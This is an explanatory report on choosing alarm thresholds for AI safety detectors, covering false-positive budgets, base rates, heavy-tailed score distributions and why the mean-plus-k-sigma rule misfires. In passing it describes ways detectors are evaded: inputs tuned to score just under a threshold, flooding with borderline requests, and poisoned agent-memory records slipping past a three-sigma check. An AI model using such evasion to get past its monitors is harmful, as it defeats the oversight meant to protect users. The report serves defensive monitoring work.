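# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety detectors when scores are heavy tailed and shifting

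## What does a detector's threshold decide, and why is it hard to set?

A safety detector gives each item in an AI system's traffic a suspicion score, which is higher the more the item looks like misuse or an attack. An item might be a user's request, a model's reply or an AI agent's whole session. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The threshold therefore determines how many harmless users the system bothers and how many attacks it misses. It is hard to set well, mostly because the operator has to control the rate of false alarms, which are rare, using a limited sample of ordinary traffic.

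Scores come mainly from two kinds of detector, text classifiers and probes. A text classifier reads words and is usually a language model fine-tuned for the job. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned classifiers on synthetic examples that it generated from written rules about what its model Claude should and should not help with. A probe is a small model, sometimes only a weighted sum, that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the language model computes while it processes text. Probes are appealing because they add little computation. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra work, whereas checking everything with a second model of similar ability could double the computation. The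 linear probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put on a 27-billion-parameter model in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion.

Operators can also ask a language model how suspicious an item is instead of training a detector, but the scores are very coarse. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, on a corpus of nearly 40,000 emails, and got only 11 distinct values. Such a score allows only a few distinct thresholds, which makes many error rates impossible to achieve.

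### From score to action

An alarm can trigger a block, a human review or a hand-off to another detector, and the right threshold depends heavily on which. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude, a probe scores every exchange. Exchanges above its threshold go to a larger text classifier, and the system refuses only if a weighted combination of the two scores is also high. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm from the probe uses some computation but goes unnoticed by users. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on one probe. Their system clears everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

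The same score can trigger several actions, each at a different threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a security product that blocks at a threshold that 0.1% of benign items exceed, alerts at one that 1% exceed, and escalates at one that 10% exceed. Bista and colleagues use four tiers for email: automatic clearance, analyst review, specialist escalation, and a reversible block.

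Setting a threshold is partly a decision about who should bear the errors. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 models, and a less capable model answers many of the requests they block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company deliberately set these classifiers to fire on some requests it knew were probably benign, with a much larger safety margin than in earlier launches. That choice is defensible, but it is a policy choice and could not have been settled by a statistical method.

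### Terms for counting errors

For a threshold t, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that score above t, and the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that score above t. Raising t can only lower both rates. An operator that will accept an FPR of at most alpha, its false-positive budget, therefore wants the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within alpha.

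The FPR that matters is the one on future traffic, which nobody can observe in advance. The operator has to infer it from a calibration set: n benign items that played no part in training the detector. (Training tends to push down the scores of the benign items it uses, so a threshold based on those would probably sit too low.)

The inference needs an assumption that links the calibration set to future traffic. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change their joint distribution. If the n calibration scores and the score of the next benign item are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Its chance of being the highest is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent.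 For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that exchangeability alone does not support a bound that holds with high probability over the choice of calibration set, because such a bound requires independent items.

The operator first has to choose the alarm unit, which is the unit over which false alarms are counted. If a detector scores every token, the operator could count false alarms per token, per reply or per conversation, and the rates differ a lot. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor fires at any step in it, while Gao counts over the agent's whole task, which is the unit someone has to review.

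### Why a good ranking is not enough

Papers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

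This definition doesn't include a threshold, and nearly all of the area lies at false-positive rates that no operator would tolerate. The part below a 1% false-positive rate can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. If 1% of benign items outscore every harmful item, and every harmful item outscores the other 99% of benign items, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches nothing at any false-positive budget below 1%.

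Real detectors come close to this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read model internals, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak (prompts that get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse). On Llama-3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of attacks that append an adversarial suffix, yet caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% budget. On Llama-2, its detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. At a 1% budget, no detector averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families, although average AUROC went as high as 0.962. The exact figures may not carry over to larger systems, because these were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attackers were also not trying to evade the detectors, so detection could be lower against attackers who were.

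Gao found a smaller gap between AUROC and detection. Monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 at spotting high-stakes inputs and 0.935 at predicting refusals. At thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) budget, they caught 64% and 72%. Part of the shortfall comes from a cautious threshold rather than poor ranking. Gao had only 69 benign calibration items for the high-stakes inputs, and the realised FPR was 0.7%, far under budget. AUROC and usefulness can also move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to concentrate on the low-FPR end of the curve, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

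AUROC is least informative when all the detectors being compared score close to the maximum, as good detectors now do. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), methods with AUROCs above 0.96 differed across models by up to 34 percentage points in detection at 1% FPR. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) improved detection at 1% FPR by 35.55% over a baseline that already had an AUROC of 0.974.

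### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives one million benign requests and 100 harmful ones, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows the outcome at three false-positive rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the flag rate is the share of all requests that raise an alarm.

| FPR | False alarms | True alarms | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
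| 1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 1.009% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% | 0.109% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47.4% | 0.019% |

At 1% FPR, more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. A better detection rate hardly helps: catching all 100 harmful requests would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Writing π for the share of traffic that is harmful, the general formula is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

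When π is small, an individual alarm is worth believing only if the FPR is about as small as π. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions by other models, tries to correct for it by reporting precision at a prevalence of 8%, using a figure for malicious user queries as a stand-in. Precision depends heavily on the prevalence chosen. At 8% prevalence, alarms from the detector in the top row of the table would be right 89% of the time.

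Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of benign sessions that resemble attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. So even a correct value of π isn't enough to determine precision, because the mix of easy and hard benign sessions varies from one service to another.

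Operators can rarely measure their FPR directly because nobody has labelled the live traffic, but they can measure the flag rate. The flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR for any detector that fires more often on harmful items than on benign ones. The two rates are close in the top row of the table, but in the bottom row the flag rate is nearly twice the FPR. They are easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues define their system's 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which was presumably somewhat lower.

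### Calibrating on benign traffic alone

An operator could choose the threshold by weighing both kinds of error on labelled data. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions that look like attacks. These weights reflect real priorities, but the resulting threshold depends on which attacks are in the validation data, and the method doesn't hold the false-positive rate to a fixed budget.

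Berlin argues for using benign data alone because the FPR depends only on that data. Benign traffic is plentiful and changes fairly slowly. Attacks are few, hard to label and likely to change as soon as a defence works, so a threshold that relies on a sample of them soon becomes outdated. However, benign calibration gives no information about detection. A useless detector can still meet its false-positive budget, so the operator has to check the TPR separately.

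The benign sample also has to represent legitimate traffic. Bista and colleagues warn that items confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of that traffic. If most of them got that label because an earlier detector cleared them automatically, the high-scoring benign items will be missing and the threshold will be too low.

"Calibration" can mean setting a false-positive rate or estimating the probability of harm. Platt scaling and isotonic regression do the second, by fitting a curve from the score to the chance that an item is harmful. That chance depends on how much of the fitting data was harmful. If half of it was, harmful items get a calibrated score of 0.9 nine times as often as benign items do. On the service in the table, where about one request in 10,000 is harmful, an item with that score has only about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. A false-positive calibration does not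 change with the prevalence of harmful items. Berlin's method rescales every new version of a detector so that the threshold is always 0.5 and 0.1% of benign items exceed it. At that false-positive rate, an alarm in the table is correct about one time in twelve, not 99.9% of the time.

### Four rules and what upsets them

Four rules for getting from benign scores to a threshold cover most of current practice:

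- The sigma rule takes the mean of the benign scores and adds a fixed number k of standard deviations.
- The empirical quantile is the score that a fraction alpha of the calibration set exceeds.
- A conformal threshold is an order statistic, meaning the score at a given rank in the sorted calibration set, at a rank that makes a new exchangeable benign item exceed it with probability at most alpha.
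- Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest benign scores only and extends it, if necessary beyond anything in the calibration set.

All four depend on the calibration set resembling later traffic, but traffic changes when users find new uses for a model or a product launches in another language. The calibration set may also be unrepresentative from the start, if the developer builds it from tidy public prompts that look little like what people type. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated prompts often exceeded their budget several times over on real conversations. An attacker can also search for inputs that score just under the threshold, which sharply lowers the detection rate without changing the false-positive rate. An attacker who can influence the calibration data or flood the service with borderline requests may push the false-positive rate off target as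 well.

Even when traffic is stable and nobody is attacking, the threshold is hard to set because a small false-positive budget puts it far out in the upper tail of the benign scores, where data are thin. With 10,000 calibration items and a budget of 0.01%, about one item should lie above the threshold. By Berlin's planning rule, estimating an FPR of 0.01% to within a quarter of its value takes about 640,000 benign items. The benign items that score this high may also be unusual. A study by He and colleagues traces many false alarms to legitimate expert discussions of biology and chemistry, in which a few sensitive terms dominate the probe's score. If scores like these thin out only slowly towards the extreme, the tail is heavy, and the bulk of the benign data is a poor guide to where the threshold should go.

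## Are the scores of safety detectors heavy tailed, and how can one tell?

Some detectors probably do have heavy-tailed scores, at least over the range where an operator would put a threshold, but hardly anyone has published measurements. The answer also depends on the score's scale, because the same detector's scores can have a heavy tail on one scale and a light tail on another.

### Tail classes and the shape parameter

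A tail is heavy if extreme scores become rare more slowly than they would under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard formal definition. Let P(S > s) be the chance that a score S exceeds s. The tail is heavy if, for every positive t, e^(ts) × P(S > s) grows without limit as s increases. By this definition, the normal and exponential distributions are not heavy tailed.

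The shape parameter γ (gamma) is another way to classify tails. If γ is positive, the tail is a power law, and P(S > s) falls roughly as s^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.5, for example, doubling the threshold leaves about a quarter as many scores above it. If γ is zero, the tail thins out faster than any power law, as exponential and normal tails do. If γ is negative, scores have an upper limit. The variance is infinite when γ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is infinite when γ is 1 or more.

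| Distribution | γ | Score that 1% exceed | Score that 0.01% exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Lognormal (e to the power of a standard normal) | 0 | 10.2 | 41.2 |
| Power law, P(S > s) = s^(−2) | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

The lognormal row shows that a tail can be heavy even when γ is zero. The tail class matters for small false-positive budgets because the lognormal and power-law thresholds are nearly equal at 1% but differ by a factor of more than two at 0.01%.

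Strictly speaking, the scores of a language-model detector are never heavy tailed. A model with a finite context window can receive only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over the range it covers, which is the sense that matters for setting a threshold.

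### The same detector on different scales

Many classifiers compute an unbounded number, the logit, and then convert it to a score p between 0 and 1. The logit equals log(p / (1 − p)). Because p cannot exceed 1, it cannot have a power-law tail, but the logit can. If the upper tail of the logit is exponential with mean 0.5, then γ is 0 for the logit, −0.5 for p, and +0.5 for the odds, p / (1 − p). All three scales put the items in the same order, so a threshold set by rank flags the same items on each, but a threshold based on a mean and standard deviation, or on a fitted tail, generally flags different items on different scales.

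Squaring a score has a similar effect, since it doubles any positive γ. This matters for detectors that score an item by its squared distance from typical data. If the data are normally distributed, that squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a threshold directly. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (Tonini, Vandin and colleagues, 2024) could not use this threshold for a paper-making machine, because the machine's sensor readings were far from normally distributed even when nothing was wrong.

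*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much the scale can matter for a real classifier. Zhou had four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters complete 30,000 prompts each, and scored the completions with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. On the 0-to-1 scale, the top 5% of scores gave estimates of γ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. On the logit scale, the top 1% gave estimates between −0.18 and 0.00. The fitted curve matched the data for all four models on the logit scale, but for only one on the 0-to-1 scale.

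Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed result to the upper limit on the scores. Average scores below 0.01 probably also contributed. Scores that small almost equal the corresponding odds, so they can follow a power law until they get close to 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, using the top 1% of the 0-to-1 scores instead of the top 5% moved the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of the highest scores were clustered just below 1. The logit estimates are much more believable, but they don't describe the tail of benign scores because the completions included toxic ones.

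### Where heavy tails could come from

A few enormous activations could dominate a linear probe's weighted sum. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. Newer models have them too. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 versions of recent open models on 5,000 texts and found that each model's largest activation ranged from the hundreds to about 700,000. A model's size is a poor guide to its largest activation. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reached 1,512.

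Massive activations don't necessarily make probe scores heavy tailed. Sun and colleagues found that these activations sit in a few fixed dimensions, appear on particular tokens such as the first one, and barely change with the input. Such an activation would shift every item's score by about the same amount. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single channel that triggers them once its value is extreme enough. A probe with weight on the dimensions where they occur might therefore produce two clusters of token scores rather than a long smooth tail.

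Ordinary activations can also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, by an amount that depends on the model and the part of it measured. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the activations entering a model's attention and feed-forward blocks as roughly normal, and those inside the blocks as closer to a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to the spread and is 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis exceeded 30 in parts of Qwen2.5's attention layers but stayed below 10 in models with a simpler form of attention.

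*Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted Student's t-distributions to activations. The fitted degrees of freedom, ν, averaged 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.98 for LLaMA2-7B. Since a t-distribution has γ = 1/ν, these averages would imply γ of around 0.6 and 0.3. This is weak evidence about the tail, because a curve fitted to all the data mostly reflects the middle of the distribution.

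A probe adds up thousands of activations, and such sums are usually closer to normal than their parts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) tests this most directly, using randomly weighted sums of activations, which are effectively untrained linear probes. The largest of 100,000 normal values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations out. In layer 8 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest value of one random sum was 4.5 standard deviations out, but in layer 29 the median largest value over 5,000 sums was 8.0. Most of the layers studied, across language, vision, protein and genomic models, were close to normal. The kurtosis of the individual dimensions predicted the kurtosis of the sums almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), so it is an easy way to spot a risky layer. Still, training could concentrate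 a probe's weight on a few unusual dimensions, so its scores may have heavier tails than a random sum.

Taking a maximum is another possible cause. Gao, for instance, scores a whole task by its highest item score. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on industrial anomaly detection, gives the classical result that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a distribution that depends only on γ. The maximum has the same γ as the individual scores, so taking it cannot turn a light tail into a power law. If the scores already have a power-law tail, though, the maximum grows quickly with input length. With γ = 0.5, a hundred times as many tokens makes the typical maximum ten times larger, whereas for normal scores, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises it only from 3.2 to 4.3 standard deviations. Maxima of normal scores are also skewed. Their distribution slowly approaches a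 limit in which about 1.2% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.135% for a normal distribution.

The most likely cause of heavy tails in a general-purpose service is probably pooling traffic whose scores have different spreads. Suppose that 99% of benign scores come from a standard normal distribution, and the other 1%, perhaps from specialists with unusual questions, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.24, so the standard deviation is about 1.11.

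| Distance above the mean | Pooled scores beyond it | Normal scores beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 overall standard deviations | 0.29% | 0.135% |
| 5 overall standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.00003% |

About twice as many pooled scores lie beyond three standard deviations as a normal distribution would predict, and more than 4,000 times as many lie beyond five. The unusual 1% of traffic supplies about 86% of the scores beyond three standard deviations and practically all of those beyond five. Yet the pooled distribution has γ = 0 and isn't heavy tailed by the formal definition, because far enough out it matches the tail of the wider normal. This doesn't help an operator with a budget of 0.1%, whose threshold would never be that far out.

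Zhou's second scorer seems to be a real case of pooling. It measured how improbable each completion was under a language model, and a single tail curve did not fit the scores for any of the models. The highest scores went to odd material such as web-page code, boilerplate and leftover end markers.

### Reading the tail from a sample

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows the sorted scores against the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the reference is right apart from location and scale, the points form a straight line. An upward bend at the right-hand end means that the tail is heavier than the reference. Using an exponential reference avoids the common mistake of calling a tail heavy because it bends upwards against a normal reference. Exponential scores also bend upwards against a normal reference, although their tail is not heavy.

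The last few points on the plot matter most but are also the noisiest. *Weak limits for exploratory plots in the analysis of extremes* (2010) points out that one data set gives only one plot, which is often too little to judge whether a departure from the expected shape is due to chance. It derives confidence bounds to help make that judgment.

The mean-excess plot shows, for each cutoff u, the average amount by which the scores above u exceed it. *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) gives the usual reading, in which a rising plot indicates a heavy tail, a flat plot an exponential one, and a falling plot a lighter one. For a power law with γ below 1, the plot eventually becomes a straight line with slope γ / (1 − γ). The method requires a finite mean, as *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) notes. When γ is 1 or more, one can still draw the plot from a sample, but the quantity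 it estimates is infinite. For this reason, *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the plot as being of limited value for heavy tails and proposes an alternative that does not require a finite mean.

Pooling traffic can also make the mean excess suggest a heavy tail when the tail is light. In the example above, the mean excess is 0.77 at a cutoff of 2, 2.80 at a cutoff of 4, and 1.87 at a cutoff of 10. It rises as the wide segment takes over, then falls because the tail is light. But only about two scores in 10,000 exceed 10, so an operator with 10,000 calibration scores would see only the rise.

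The Hill estimator estimates γ by dividing each of the m largest scores by the (m + 1)th largest and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. An analyst usually plots the estimate against m and looks for a range where it is roughly constant. The estimate is noisy when m is small, but a large m includes scores that are not part of the tail.

The Hill estimator works only for power laws. It can't return a negative number, and it can be well above zero when γ is zero, so a small positive estimate is poor evidence of a heavy tail. For exponential scores with mean 1, where γ is zero, the top 100 of 10,000 give an estimate of about 0.18. Adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate to about 0.06, although the true γ is unchanged.

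Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a cutoff, as Zhou did, allows γ to be zero or negative, but it needs a lot of data. With m scores above the cutoff, the standard error is about (1 + γ)/√m, or 0.1 for 100 scores from an exponential-like tail. In a pilot with 100 scores above the cutoff, Zhou found that adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise γ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 15 times as much data, the difference shrank to 0.009. Every pilot sample had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so a good fit doesn't mean the estimate is accurate.

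The estimate also depends on the cutoff. Even on the logit scale, each model's estimate varied across cutoffs with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, and two models appeared to differ at one of the five cutoffs but not at the other four. An analyst should report the estimate over a range of cutoffs.

### Measured tails

There seems to be no published estimate of γ for the benign scores of a probe or classifier that guards a deployed language model. Zhou's Detoxify figures are the closest substitute, and they suggest a light tail on the logit scale.

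Reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, provide some older evidence. Kwa and colleagues examined two in 2024, because they had proved that a heavy-tailed error in the reward can make a common safeguard against over-optimising it fail. Both models' scores were roughly normally distributed. The first model, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored random token sequences, and the second, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Hill plot of Starling's scores never stabilised.

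Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were harder to interpret. An outlier on the exponential Q-Q plot was a possible sign of a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was around 0.20 in the upper part of the range. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail, which is reasonable because exponential scores can produce a similar estimate. Their results come from two small models on artificial text, so they are weak evidence about user traffic.

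Evidence from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, is weaker. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for heads that reveal whether a model is about to abandon a correct answer under pressure. They shuffled the labels 200 times and recomputed each head's AUROC to see what chance alone would produce. They describe the resulting distributions as heavy tailed because, in Qwen2.5-7B, the mean plus two standard deviations was sometimes higher than any observed value could reach.

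That diagnosis is doubtful because AUROC cannot exceed 1, and a wide distribution with short tails could just as well produce a cutoff that no value reaches. Aamir and Bin Adil did not estimate γ, and their distributions are of AUROCs from shuffled data, not of scores for individual benign items.

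## What goes wrong with the mean plus k standard deviations?

The sigma rule sets the threshold at μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. The operator picks k, usually between 2 and 5. To know what false-positive rate a given k will produce, the operator has to know the shape of the score distribution, and users of the rule nearly always assume it is normal. When that assumption is wrong, the false-positive rate can be much higher or lower than intended, and the error tends to grow as the target rate gets lower.

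The rule comes from factory quality control. In the 1920s, the statistician Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, on which a measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean was a reason to inspect the production process. He chose three mainly because experience suggested that it kept wasted inspections to an acceptable number, not because it gave an exact error rate. Control charts also often plot averages of several measurements, which tend to be closer to normally distributed than single measurements. Safety detectors usually score one item at a time, without this averaging.

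The rule is still popular, partly because an operator has to store only two numbers. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes a version that runs on a microcontroller. On larger machines, speed is rarely a good reason to prefer the rule. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) timed a sigma-rule check at 1.7 microseconds and a conformal check at 12.2, and both are negligible next to a language model call. Sample size probably matters more than speed. A set of 128 calibration items is too small to estimate directly the score that one benign item in a thousand exceeds, but an operator can still compute a threshold from the set's mean and standard deviation.

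### From k to a false-positive rate

If benign scores are normal and the operator knows μ and σ exactly, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution below k. The formula also holds for any other distribution with the same share of scores above μ + kσ as a normal distribution, but the operator has the least data for checking that part of the distribution.

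Estimating μ and σ from a sample adds a smaller error. For normal scores and k = 3, the average false-positive rate is about 0.17% with 128 calibration items and 0.26% with 40, compared with 0.135% when μ and σ are known.

A Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a convenient heavy-tailed comparison, because its shape parameter γ is 1/3 and its variance is finite. The variance is 3, so dividing the scores by √3 gives them a standard deviation of 1. The false-positive rate at k is then

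½ − (1/π) × [arctan k + k / (1 + k²)].

The table compares it with the normal distribution, the exponential distribution, and the worst case for any distribution with a finite variance.

| k | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Exponential | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.03% | 4.98% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.69% | 1.83% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% | 0.25% | 3.85% |

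At k = 2, the t-distribution gives slightly fewer false alarms than the normal distribution. The two give the same number at a k of about 2.1. At k = 3, the t-distribution gives five times as many as the normal, and at k = 5, more than 5,000 times as many.

The sign changes because the two distributions have the same variance, but in the t-distribution a few extreme scores account for much of it, so the other scores must lie closer to the mean. As a result, slightly fewer scores exceed a threshold two standard deviations above the mean than would if the scores were normal. Further out, the normal tail shrinks roughly as e^(−k²/2), while the t-distribution's tail shrinks as 1/k³, so the ratio between them grows without limit. A 0.1% budget requires k = 3.09 for normal scores and k = 5.9 for the t-distribution.

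The exponential column shows that the rule can fail even without a heavy tail. The exponential distribution is skewed, with all of its extreme scores on the high side. At k = 3, its false-positive rate is nearly 14 times the normal distribution's and higher than the t-distribution's.

The worst case comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

P(S ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

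Without normality, the remaining guarantee is that at most 1 / (1 + k²) of scores exceed the threshold, which is very weak. Setting this bound equal to a budget of 0.1% gives k = √999, or about 31.6. A 0.01% budget needs k of about 100. A threshold that high would usually miss nearly every attack, and for a score between 0 and 1 it may well be above 1.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact for a distribution with a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of scores at μ + kσ and the rest at μ − σ/k. Real scores seldom look like that. If the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality lowers the k needed for a 0.1% budget to about 21, which is still too high to be much use. Both inequalities require the true μ and σ, and neither applies to a power-law tail with γ of 0.5 or more, because its variance is infinite.

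### Error rates in practice

Besanson's experiment shows the change of sign in real data. Its system forecasts how many tokens an AI agent's next step will use, and allows the step only if an upper bound on the forecast fits within the remaining budget. This spending control poses the same statistical problem as a safety detector. A step that uses more tokens than its upper bound corresponds to a benign item that scores above the threshold.

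Besanson fitted the forecast to public ChatGPT conversations and compared two upper bounds on 21,088 replies from conversations held back for testing. The sigma rule added a multiple of the standard deviation, while the conformal bound used the rank of past errors. When the sigma rule was supposed to let 40% of replies exceed its bound, 33.6% did. At a target of 5%, 8.0% exceeded it, and at a target of 2%, 5.2% did. The conformal bound was never off by more than half a percentage point for targets between 1% and 40%.

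Skewness was probably the main cause of the rule's errors. The forecast errors had a skewness of 0.78, but their kurtosis was only 3.22, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The standard first-order correction for skewness alone predicts the directions of the rule's errors and accounts for most of their size. The rule can therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.6 at a 2% budget even when the data don't look very unusual.

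*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the sigma rule to a monitor that checks the internals of image-processing models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. One score measures how much the attention heads focus on the same part of an image, and the other measures how much the heads differ in how narrowly they focus. Each score has a threshold three standard deviations above its mean on 128 ordinary images from an unrelated collection, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

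Huang and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm below 0.15%. Even for perfectly normal scores, that figure covers only one of the two, and the limit for both together is 0.27%. The table shows results on clean images in tests against four backdoor attacks. To check normality, its second column gives the share of clean test images that fall more than three standard deviations from their own mean, in either direction, on the score that matters most for that attack. A normal distribution would give 0.27%.

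| Attack | Beyond 3 standard deviations of the test images' own mean | FPR of that score alone | FPR of the monitor | FPR with 99th-percentile thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.21% | 0.54% | 1.58% | 4.29% |
| TrojViT | 0.91% | 4.22% | 5.94% | 5.14% |
| BadCLIP | 0.39% | 0.02% | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| BadVision | 0.32% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 6.32% |

The shape of the distribution explains only a small part of these errors. In the BadVision test, 0.32% of the clean images were more than three standard deviations from their own mean, but 3.00% exceeded the threshold. Most of the gap must come from a μ and σ that did not fit the test images, and sampling noise with 128 items is too small to account for it. For BadCLIP, switching the calibration images from wildlife to food photographs raised the false-positive rate from 0.17% to 8.52%.

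TrojViT is the only case where the tail looks clearly non-normal. More than three times as many scores lie beyond three standard deviations as expected under a normal distribution, although Huang and colleagues argue that the scores differ from normal only near the peak, where 77.7% lie within one standard deviation of the mean instead of 68.3%. A t-distribution has the same combination of a tall peak and too many extreme values.

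Huang and colleagues also argue for the sigma rule because it gave fewer false alarms than a 99th-percentile threshold in three of the four tests. This isn't a fair comparison, because the percentile threshold was set to allow a false-positive rate of 1% per score, more than seven times what the sigma rule allows. In the three tests where both rules exceeded their limits, the percentile thresholds' false-positive rates were two to three times their combined limit of 2%, while the sigma rule's were 6 to 22 times its limit of 0.27%.

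### Thresholds that end up too high

Extreme calibration scores can push the threshold up so far that the detector misses real attacks. Suppose that 999 benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one more benign item scores 50. The standard deviation of all 1,000 scores is 1.87, and the three-sigma threshold rises from 3 to about 5.7. The detector now misses an attack that scores 5. If the calibration sample contains no such extreme score, the threshold is too low. With heavy-tailed scores, the estimated standard deviation therefore varies a lot from one calibration set to the next.

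The problem is worse when the operator computes μ and σ from the same items the detector is screening. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) does this to find poisoned records in an AI agent's memory, flagging any record whose score is unusually far below the average of the current records. Cantelli's inequality also holds for the items in a data set, so at most 10% of them can be three or more standard deviations below the mean. If an attacker poisons 15% of the records and they all get the same score, that score can be at most 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, however low it is. A three-sigma rule would flag none of them, and it could never flag anything in a set of ten or fewer records.

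When scores have an upper limit, the threshold can also end up above it. For example, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The mean plus two standard deviations is 1.08, so no item can trigger the alarm.

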